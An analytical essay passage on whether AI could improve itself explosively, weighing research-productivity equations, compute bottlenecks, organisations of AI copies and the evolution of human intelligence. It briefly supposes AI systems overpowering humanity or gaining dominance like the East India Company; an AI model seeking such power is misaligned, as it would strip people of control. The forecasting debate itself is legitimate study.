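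Yudkowsky thinks the loop was too weak, for two reasons. First, the tools helped with only a small part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the hard part of writing is thinking. Second, the team produced only a small share of the advances it relied on. If a group creates 1% of the advances it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

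The loss of funding makes the evidence less clear, since nobody knows what the team would have done with another 20 years. However, tools that made their users many times more productive would probably have attracted money. Yudkowsky's explanation is useful because it identifies what would have to change. An AI system that does the thinking as well as the typing removes the first weakness. The second shrinks only to the extent that an AI company makes its own advances. If the company created half of the advances it used, a 50% boost to its own work would speed up its overall progress by 25%, which is a large gain, but it would still depend on others for the other half.

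### An organisation of AI copies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued in a 2019 LessWrong post that advanced AI would greatly increase economies of scale. In his account, firms stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from people having different interests. For example, employees may hide bad news or compete for promotion, so managers have to watch them. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, most of this cost would disappear, and the firm could grow much larger.

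The argument assumes that developers can make the copies loyal, but they may not be able to. Copies with separate tasks could also develop separate aims, as a firm's departments do. And a larger firm doesn't necessarily improve faster.

In a fully automated firm, staff turnover and the difficulty of copying good practice would matter much less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in a 2025 essay that such a firm could copy whole teams that work well, as well as single workers. Practices in the Indian plants disappeared when managers left, but a company can store a trained AI system and start it again years later. An owner of ten automated factories could run them all the same way, although local conditions would still differ.

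Communication would be faster, but it would still take work. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, a programmer explained that large databases can spread data over many machines so that the total work of finding it grows only as n log n, where n is the number of machines. Going from a thousand machines to a million would then only double the work per machine. Another participant replied that not every problem can be divided up so easily. If a tenth of the work in a project has to be done in sequence, a million copies can finish the project at most ten times as fast as one.

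Copies also share their mistakes. AI Impacts notes that the average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than any one guess, because random errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone makes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand copies' guesses is only about as accurate as the average of guesses from two people whose errors are unrelated. A company could use different models or train copies differently, but would lose some of the advantages of having identical workers.

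In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme doubts that teams of AI agents will become a collective superintelligence just because people achieve more together than alone. He points out that people in groups also make each other more stupid, and that science produces less and less for the money spent on it. Perhaps the gains and losses from working together now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents that start from human knowledge would not get much further than people have. Holme says that nobody knows whether this is so, and he would prefer not to argue from human society at all. His doubt is fair, but he gives no reason why the gains and losses should balance at exactly the level people have reached.

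### What the case supports

The slow improvement of firms is weak evidence that an organisation of AI copies would improve slowly. Firms improve slowly largely because managers don't know what works elsewhere, employees leave, and good practices don't spread easily. All of these problems would be smaller for AI copies, because they are software. The learning curve and the Engelbart case apply better to AI, because an automated laboratory would still depend on experiments and on suppliers that improve at their own pace. A forecast of rapid improvement therefore depends on how much of the whole process the AI copies would carry out.

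Firms outperform individuals, but this seldom gives them control over everyone else. A firm like Walmart competes with other large companies, and its lead over them is much smaller than its lead over any individual.

One exception is the East India Company, a London trading firm that ruled much of India for about a century, until the British government took over in 1858. It had an army and the support of a powerful state, and rival rulers were often divided. A company can therefore gain enormous power when its opponents can't match its resources or act together. Whether an AI organisation could do the same would depend on how far ahead of other AI organisations it was and how quickly they could catch up.

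## What the record of scientific progress shows

Science as a whole cannot improve by copying a better example, as a badly run firm can. It advances only when researchers discover something new, and each discovery gives later researchers better tools and ideas. In the essay that MIRI's reply quotes, Chollet therefore calls science possibly the closest thing we can observe to a self-improving AI. He believes that scientific progress is linear even though the effort behind it has grown exponentially, and he expects self-improving AI to do no better.

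### Is progress linear?

According to figures Chollet cited in 2012, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers became a million times faster after 1960. Yet he judged that physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before, and that most of the best algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks this is because the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries, and later work gets harder about as fast as effort grows.

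Chollet illustrated this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random importance and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the highest total importance. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that impact falls exponentially, so exponentially growing effort brings only linear progress.

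His figures don't show an exponential decline. Such a decline removes the same share each time, so after a fall from 801 to 310, the third researcher should have contributed about 120, but the actual figure was 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to 801 times the square root of the number of researchers. The mathematics of his set-up gives roughly the same rule until researchers have found about two-thirds of everything of value. Under this rule, a hundred times as much effort yields ten times as much knowledge. If effort grows exponentially, so does knowledge, at half the rate.

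The stagnation in Chollet's model of a self-improving AI follows from his assumption that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which puts a ceiling on the AI's total knowledge and therefore on its speed. He accepts that growth could look exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make, but he doesn't estimate how many there are in AI. He also says he had no data, and tells readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

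Chollet claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replies that world output is an obvious counterexample, and that it kept growing exponentially because people found ways around the shortages that might have stopped it. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas software can copy its knowledge.

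World output is weak evidence about science, because it also grows when there are more workers and machines. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did for chess ratings. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, so the count has grown exponentially while its logarithm has grown linearly. A forecaster learns more from how much research each doubling took than from the shape of the curve.

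### The rising cost of improvement

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research effort progress takes. They define research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the yearly pay of highly educated workers, so $20 million at $100,000 each counts as 200 people.

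Chip density grew by about 35% a year, but by the 2010s maintaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. The data on individual companies are poorer, but they show a decline at more than 85% of the firms in the sample, averaging about 10% a year.

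Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the US economy fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, fell by almost half. They used figures for the whole economy, which include new fields, to test whether new fields make up for the decline of older ones, as when electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed both. Chollet also considered this possibility and argued that new fields get harder to open too.

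The study supports Chollet's premise that discoveries get harder, but not his conclusion that progress is linear. In most of these cases, exponentially growing effort produced fairly steady exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Waste can't easily explain the decline. A constant level of waste would lower research productivity equally in every year. If growing waste explained the whole 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, about 94% of that research would now have to be wasted, even if none was in the early 1970s.

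Yudkowsky's point about starting from nothing is stronger. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn first. Automation would remove this part of the difficulty.

### The research equation

A forecaster who wants to apply this record to AI needs to separate how hard discoveries get from how many researchers are looking for them. The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, did this in 1995 with an equation that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives as

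dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, or the quality of the software in models of AI research.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), as before, is how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers work only 41% faster.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the team can achieve.

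Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, δL^λ A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. When growth is steady, λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L, both of which researchers can estimate from historical records.

Human research has only a loose connection between A and L, since a denser chip doesn't create more chip engineers. Automated research has a direct one. If C is the available computing power and A is the amount of research labour that each unit of it yields, then L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

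dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises because the added researchers outweigh the rising difficulty.

Several papers, including *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which can be confused with the growth exponent. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 5 and the growth exponent is 1.8.

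### Chips and the whole economy

Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so λ/β for chips is about 5. Across the US economy, total factor productivity grew by roughly 1.5% a year and research effort by 4.3%, so λ/β is about a third.

These ratios imply that research gets harder at very different rates in the two cases. Each doubling of chip density took about 15% more research effort than the one before, whereas each doubling of productivity across the economy would take about eight times as much. This difference is not visible in the figures for research productivity, which fell faster in chips than in the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen so fast in chips because research effort grew so fast.

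Suppose λ is 1 and each field's output could do its research, so that every doubling of A also doubled the number of researchers. If the first doubling took a year, a field like chips would complete ten doublings in about 2.3 years. A field like the whole economy would need about 350,000 years, since each doubling would take four times as long as the last. A lower λ reduces the contrast but doesn't remove it. If λ is 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.4 for chips and 0 for the economy, which means the economy would grow linearly.

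The forecast depends largely on whether the forecaster uses chips or the whole economy as the reference class. Chips look like the better match, because AI software is also a single technology with measurable targets, while the economy includes services such as haircuts and court cases. Chip density also fits the equation fairly well, since twice as many transistors can run roughly twice as many AI workers. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which buys equipment as well as labour. If AI supplied extra labour without extra equipment, progress would be slower than their ratio implies.

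### Estimates for AI software

The alternative is to measure AI research itself. Forethought finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means λ/β is probably above 1. If it is, Forethought expects that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed supply of chips.

Chan and colleagues report more recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so the ratio is clearly above 1 in only one of the three areas.

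Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that training efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, meaning that training a model of given ability then takes half as much computing power. Under full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research 2.6-fold, while duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. Part of the gain probably came from something else that grew along with the number of researchers, such as computing power. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years instead of 17 months, which is still very fast. A lower ratio would make a much bigger difference. At 0.7, the bottom of one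 interval, progress would slow, with successive doublings taking 4.5, 6 and 8 months.

The table compares these cases, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Field | λ/β | β | Growth exponent r | Successive doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1, 0.57, 0.33, 0.19 |
| AI software, average of central estimates | 1.4 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1, 0.82, 0.68, 0.56 |
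| AI software, low estimate | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 |
| Whole US economy | 0.33 | 3 | −1 | 1, 4, 16, 64 |

The inputs are also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. Most estimates also ignore gains from later stages of training and from better software tools around the model, so the true ratio could be higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for measurements of the return to research when growth is not steady, and any intelligence explosion would be far from steady.

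Even if λ/β is below 1, automation could bring a burst of rapid progress, after which the pace would decline. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per day. A day of research takes a model about 500,000 tokens, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of people. Going from 5,000 researchers to 2 million, the low end of that range, is a 400-fold increase, which would make research 20 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research.

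### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips as it copies software. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times more would speed it up by as much. If the supply of chips stayed the same, the added researchers would have to share them and might not speed up progress at all.

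Chollet went further, claiming that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast, and that giving researchers who think at normal speed computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. His first guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, in which case growth would be faster than exponential only if β were below 0.57. So even if the guess is right and Chollet's claim is wrong, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow.

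Past growth in computing power makes λ/β hard to estimate. Suppose software improved by 10% a year while the number of researchers grew by 5% and computing power for experiments by 15%. Ignoring computing power would give a λ/β of 10/5, or 2. If a given percentage increase in computing power helps research as much as the same increase in researchers, the correct figure is 10/(5 + 15), or 0.5. On a fixed supply of chips, a value of 2 would mean an explosion, while 0.5 would mean a slowdown. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason existing estimates may be too high. Some improvements also work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

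Forethought answers the concern about computing power by pointing out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if small experiments are enough. But the reply fails if researchers can trust an idea only after it works at nearly the size of the best current models. Better algorithms also let companies train larger models, so each test has to be larger too, and the number of useful tests stays about the same.

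According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and more research might improve those predictions. An AI company could test whether experiments have to grow by comparing the same ideas at several scales and checking how often the idea that works best in small tests also works best in a large model.

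Automating hardware research as well would relax the limit. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help each other and an economy that spends some of its extra output on research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

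The model must stop being realistic before then, partly because new chip factories take years to build. But Davidson and colleagues do show that the supply of chips might not stay fixed if AI research succeeds. Their result depends on how quickly the hardest tasks are automated, and there are no good data on that.

### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses declining research productivity to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, for example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. In the 2000s it produced less than one. (Stricter testing probably accounts for some of this fall.)

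Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI systems would be better researchers than people. He accepts that they could handle large amounts of knowledge more easily, but he says easy discoveries run out no matter who is working on the problem. Even a small decline in research productivity would slow growth substantially if it compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

The research equation already includes this effect as β, and the size of the workforce compounds too. In a field like chips, ten doublings of A make each further percentage gain about four times as hard but also provide 1,024 times as many automated researchers. In a field like the whole economy, they make each gain about a billion times as hard, and 1,024 times as many researchers are far too few to compensate. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with either an explosion or stagnation. Thorstad uses Moore's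 law, the regular doubling of chip density, as evidence for his view, but it is the case in the table most favourable to an explosion.

His argument is stronger on how long rapid growth would last. He points out that a well-known 1960 model fitted the growth of world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. Chan and colleagues agree that λ/β must eventually fall below 1, because AI will approach physical limits, and they don't know how much progress is possible before then. An estimate from the past decade can't settle that question, since β may rise as the best ideas run out.

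The advocates Thorstad quotes expect machines to become a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people. If intelligence could be measured that way, this would take seven to ten doublings. Some technologies have doubled far more times than that. By his own figures, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 25 doublings. That is a reason not to assume growth will stop soon, although the increase in transistors took ever more researchers and money.

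### More researchers or better ones

Thorstad doubts that those doublings made computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so they have the same weakness as Felten's argument. But Thorstad's objection still matters for AI research. If a system's ability as a researcher rose only with the logarithm of A, L would grow so slowly that progress would eventually slow for any β above zero.

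The objection applies to how good each AI researcher is, but not to how many there are. If software is improved to need half the computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many copies, however intelligence is measured. Thorstad's evidence therefore does not rule out an explosion in the amount of research labour, provided that more copies can do the work of better ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that greater numbers of researchers often can't replace talent. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper finds this implausible and instead measures the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If numbers can't replace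 talent, cheaper copies of today's systems will add less than the standard estimates imply. But as Chan and colleagues note, a gain in ability could then add more, because one better researcher might achieve what a million weaker ones could not.

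## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

No number of chimpanzees could do the work of one chemist. When more minds can't make up for a lack of ability, a forecaster needs evidence about how hard it is to make a better mind. The growth of our ancestors' brains provides the longest record of such evidence.

About five million years ago, those ancestors had brains of about 400 cubic centimetres, much like chimpanzees today. Early *Homo erectus* had about 800 cubic centimetres about 1.8 million years ago, and people now have about 1,350. The brain therefore grew faster in the later period, by about 300 cubic centimetres (34%) per million years, compared with about 125 (24%) in the earlier one. Yudkowsky estimates that our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while Vinding estimates about three times.

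*The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons on average, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of our planning and language. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the human brain has about three times as many neurons as the brains of gorillas and orangutans.

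### The argument from expensive brains

Yudkowsky uses this growth to argue that making better minds did not become steeply harder. He starts from the fact that our brains use about 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go to the immune system or muscle. If a little more energy for the brain would lead to more surviving offspring than the same energy used elsewhere, animals with slightly larger brains will leave more descendants. Brains then grow until a little more energy would bring the same benefit in the brain as in any other organ.

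Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking brought little benefit, brains should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough uses more efficient light bulbs to lower their bill. But our ancestors' brains grew. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people sometimes light so many more rooms that they spend more on it in total. Yudkowsky concludes that better ways of processing information made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that further thinking continued to bring benefits.

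This means that adding a gram to a brain of any given size became more valuable than it used to be, not that each added gram was worth more than the one before.

He also argues from the mathematics of natural selection. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that gives its bearers a fraction *s* more offspring has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. A 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and needs about 220,000 years. If the advantage from improving the brain had become tiny, such improvements would have almost stopped spreading, and brains would not have kept improving as they did.

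The step from ape to human took three or four times more hardware, together with whatever changed in the brain's design. That is far less than the ten- or hundredfold increase in computing hardware that some people argue each step up in intelligence takes. But it is at most two doublings, and Yudkowsky agrees that we can infer very little from it about how returns change as brains get larger.

### Cheaper food and close rivals

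Brains can also grow because running them becomes less of a burden. Suppose the first unit of brain adds 12 to an animal's fitness, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. If running each unit subtracts 12, the animal should have one unit. If running each unit subtracts only 3, it should have four. The brain quadruples in size even though returns diminish sharply and its design hasn't improved.

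Something like this may have happened. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors overcame a limit on energy that still restricts the brains of other apes. Cooking is a leading candidate for how they did so, because cooked food gives more energy for less chewing and digestion. More energy from food helps fuel every organ, so it can't fully explain why the brain's share of the body's energy also rose. But people who cook also need smaller guts, which frees energy for other organs. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* attributes brain growth to several cycles that reinforced one another, one of them metabolic. If that is right, brain size alone doesn't show how valuable extra thinking was.

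A second difficulty is that natural selection depends on the number of surviving offspring, which is a poor measure of ability. John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person they had ever met, had one child. Small differences in ability can also lead to large differences in the number of offspring. If two suitors compete and the slightly wittier one always wins, genes for wit will spread quickly even if the winner is barely better at solving problems. Yudkowsky accepts that, to the extent this happened, evolutionary history would lead us to overestimate what an AI would gain from thinking slightly better about a scientific problem, where there is no rival to beat.

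He also accepts that selection on brains probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to depend more on intelligence to survive. Stronger selection would speed up growth even if each improvement was as hard as the last, so the faster growth isn't evidence that improvement became easier.

His other argument is that steeply diminishing returns should have let other species nearly catch up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over by having far better poison. But we did have close rivals in the Neanderthals, who may have had larger brains than ours. They survived until about 40,000 years ago and disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. If modern humans helped wipe out their closest rivals, the present gap between us and the next most intelligent species exaggerates how far ahead our lineage was.

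### A scaled-up primate brain

Much of the evidence on neurons comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei. Her results suggest that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain except in its total number of neurons. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, its mass is what one would expect of a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere is also normal for a primate, and isn't the highest.

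The total number of neurons can't explain human ability by itself, however. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. About 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, so at most about 6 billion can be in the cortex. Humans have more cortical neurons than that, so counting only the cortex ranks them above elephants, as expected. But this ranking is weak evidence that cortical neurons explain human ability if the cortex was chosen because it puts humans first.

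Tripling the number of neurons may not have needed many new biological mechanisms. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in how genes are switched on, together with a longer period of growth before birth, could account for much of the increase. The cells that produce neurons multiply by dividing in two, so two extra rounds of division are enough for a fourfold increase.

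Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips, describes our brains in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* as standard primate brains, scaled up a bit and trained for longer. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between us and chimpanzees must come from better algorithms. He argues that if scaling up an early ancestor's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner, because an organ's size can change quickly.

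That argument assumes that our ancestors could have fed a larger brain sooner. If energy was the limit, growth would have been slow even with an unchanged design. But counting neurons can't show that the design stayed the same, just as counting transistors can't show that two computers run the same software. Either way, the step from apes to humans was small compared with what had already evolved, since apes could see, remember, plan and find their way around. That is a reason to doubt that engineers who can build a machine with an ape's abilities would still be far from building one with a human's.

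### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, thinks human abilities rose suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his argument. Chimpanzees gain little from inventing technology or passing on knowledge, so natural selection has hardly improved those abilities, and simple changes might improve them a great deal. When our ancestors' way of life changed, selection began to favor these abilities, and they improved quickly. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find simple improvements early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

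When a school starts to teach swimming, its pupils may improve enormously in one term. That is no reason to expect their mathematics to improve as fast soon if the school has been teaching mathematics all along.

Christiano adds that culture largely benefits groups, whereas selection acts mainly on individuals. For example, a chimpanzee who shows her neighbours how to crack nuts helps them more than herself.

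Christiano expects fast progress. In his 2021 written debate with Yudkowsky, he predicts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Growth during the four-year doubling would be several times faster than today. Yudkowsky expects AI to have little effect on total output until a system appears that can quickly overpower humanity.

Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for building nuclear reactors, yet brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics. Since evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes, Yudkowsky argues, some small change to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once. He concludes that such changes are possible in AI too, whatever its developers are aiming for, though he grants that progress should look somewhat different when they aim for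 general ability.

This is good evidence that such a change exists, but it doesn't show when AI developers would come across it. Christiano argues that they would probably come across it early, while their systems were still weak in other ways. The change gave our ancestors the capacity to learn nuclear physics, but developing the physics itself took a very long time.

Yudkowsky's examples from business are weaker. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Amazon is famous because it outgrew its rivals, so it can't show how often a small improvement has an enormous effect.

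Ngo disagrees with Christiano because people might overlook simple improvements too. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers of modern AI also choose a task and train a system to do it through an automatic process, rather than designing the system in detail. If they train for the wrong thing, they could miss an important ability, much as natural selection did. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to AI.

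A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* answered that what matters is whether people would fail to find simple changes, not whether such changes exist. People can look ahead to what would be useful, which natural selection can't, and they have human intelligence to study as an example. Ngo himself notes that human workers can make up for whatever an AI system lacks, so the system can earn money long before it is good at everything, whereas an animal with one serious weakness dies.

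Christiano's objection therefore makes the sudden jump in human intelligence a much weaker precedent for AI. AI could still improve suddenly, because developers can overlook things, and Christiano's 30% estimate shows that he takes that possibility seriously.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. Even if only one planet in a billion billion produced intelligent life, its inhabitants would see that every step toward intelligence had succeeded there, and might wrongly conclude that intelligence evolves easily. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012 because it undermines the argument that engineers should be able to build intelligence since evolution produced it without foresight.

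Yudkowsky explains one of their results with locks. Suppose many people try to open two locks, one after the other, within two hours. One lock takes anything up to 20 hours to open and the other anything up to 200, with every time in the range equally likely. Hardly anyone succeeds, but those who do spend an average of 40 minutes on each lock, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Their times therefore don't show which lock is harder.

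By the same reasoning, if evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread across billions of years on the rare planets where it succeeded. If there were five such steps and five billion years to complete them, the average gap would be about 800 million years. The chance that a particular step took less than five million years, the time from an ape-like ancestor to us, would be about 0.5%. The chance that it took less than 50 million years, roughly the time from mouse-like ancestors to us, would be about 5%.

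So if human intelligence depended on an extremely unlikely event, that event probably came before the apes, perhaps with the first cells or the first animals. This is the most useful evidence that withstands the objection, because it concerns the change from ape to human, which people compare with AI. But the calculation assumes that there were repeated chances for the event over billions of years. An event that could happen only at one moment, such as the right change of climate for one population of apes, could have been just as unlikely and still have taken very little time.

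Other clever animals suggest that evolution can reach a fair level of intelligence by more than one route. Crows and octopuses can both solve puzzles, and our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Octopus intelligence is useful evidence because we could have existed without it, whereas we would find intelligence in our own ancestry however unlikely it was to evolve. The abilities of these animals don't show how likely the remaining step to language and technology was.

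### From evolution to engineering

Even a perfect account of what was hard for evolution would not show what is hard for engineers. Yudkowsky thinks engineers should usually have the easier task, because they can plan. For example, freely turning wheels are efficient, but almost no animal has evolved one, because a half-formed wheel is useless and natural selection can keep only changes that help immediately. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and work out how to make it.

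He illustrates his conclusion with an imaginary timetable. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the mind of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million for the rest. The argument works only if AI passes through something like the mind of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky mentions that chess programs match human performance by methods that don't carry over to other tasks, and an AI could gain many human abilities this way while others remained difficult.

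Cannell, by contrast, doubts that anyone will suddenly find software thousands of times more efficient than the brain's, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced similar solutions in distantly related animals. That is a fair reason to doubt easy gains of that size. But all those animals build their brains from slow, living cells, and evolution can miss a good design indefinitely, as it did with the wheel, when no series of small, useful steps leads to it.

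### Estimates of evolution's computing power

Some forecasters have estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law to match it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated this computation at about 10^41 operations. She used this as one of several estimates in her forecast and gave it only 10% of the weight. Her lowest estimate was the computation that a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10^24 operations.

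These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Cannell estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 10^25 operations in training, which is near the lifetime figure but 16 powers of ten below the evolutionary one. Closing that gap would take 53 doublings, or 106 years at one doubling every two years. But systems trained with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations already do part of AI research.

The evolutionary figure was more of an upper limit than a prediction, because most natural selection took place in lineages that did not lead to human intelligence. The low figure, based on a single human lifetime, succeeded, but not for the reason behind it. A child learns from a few people and its own experience, whereas these models learned from an enormous collection of human writing. The lifetime figure leaves out the work of everyone who produced that writing.

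Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that, over five years, expert forecasts for the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work moved from around mid-century towards the near term. Forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect such systems within one to four years.

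### Apes and toddlers

People often say that superintelligence will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. This is a claim about what minds can accomplish, so it needs different evidence than a claim about the evolutionary search that produced them. We first need to establish how much more intelligent a human is than a chimpanzee when neither has had much help.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. Other tasks were about learning from others and understanding what they meant. On those the children scored about 74%, and both kinds of ape only about 35%.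 In one, an adult showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children copied the method, while the apes tried to break the tube or pull out the reward with their teeth.

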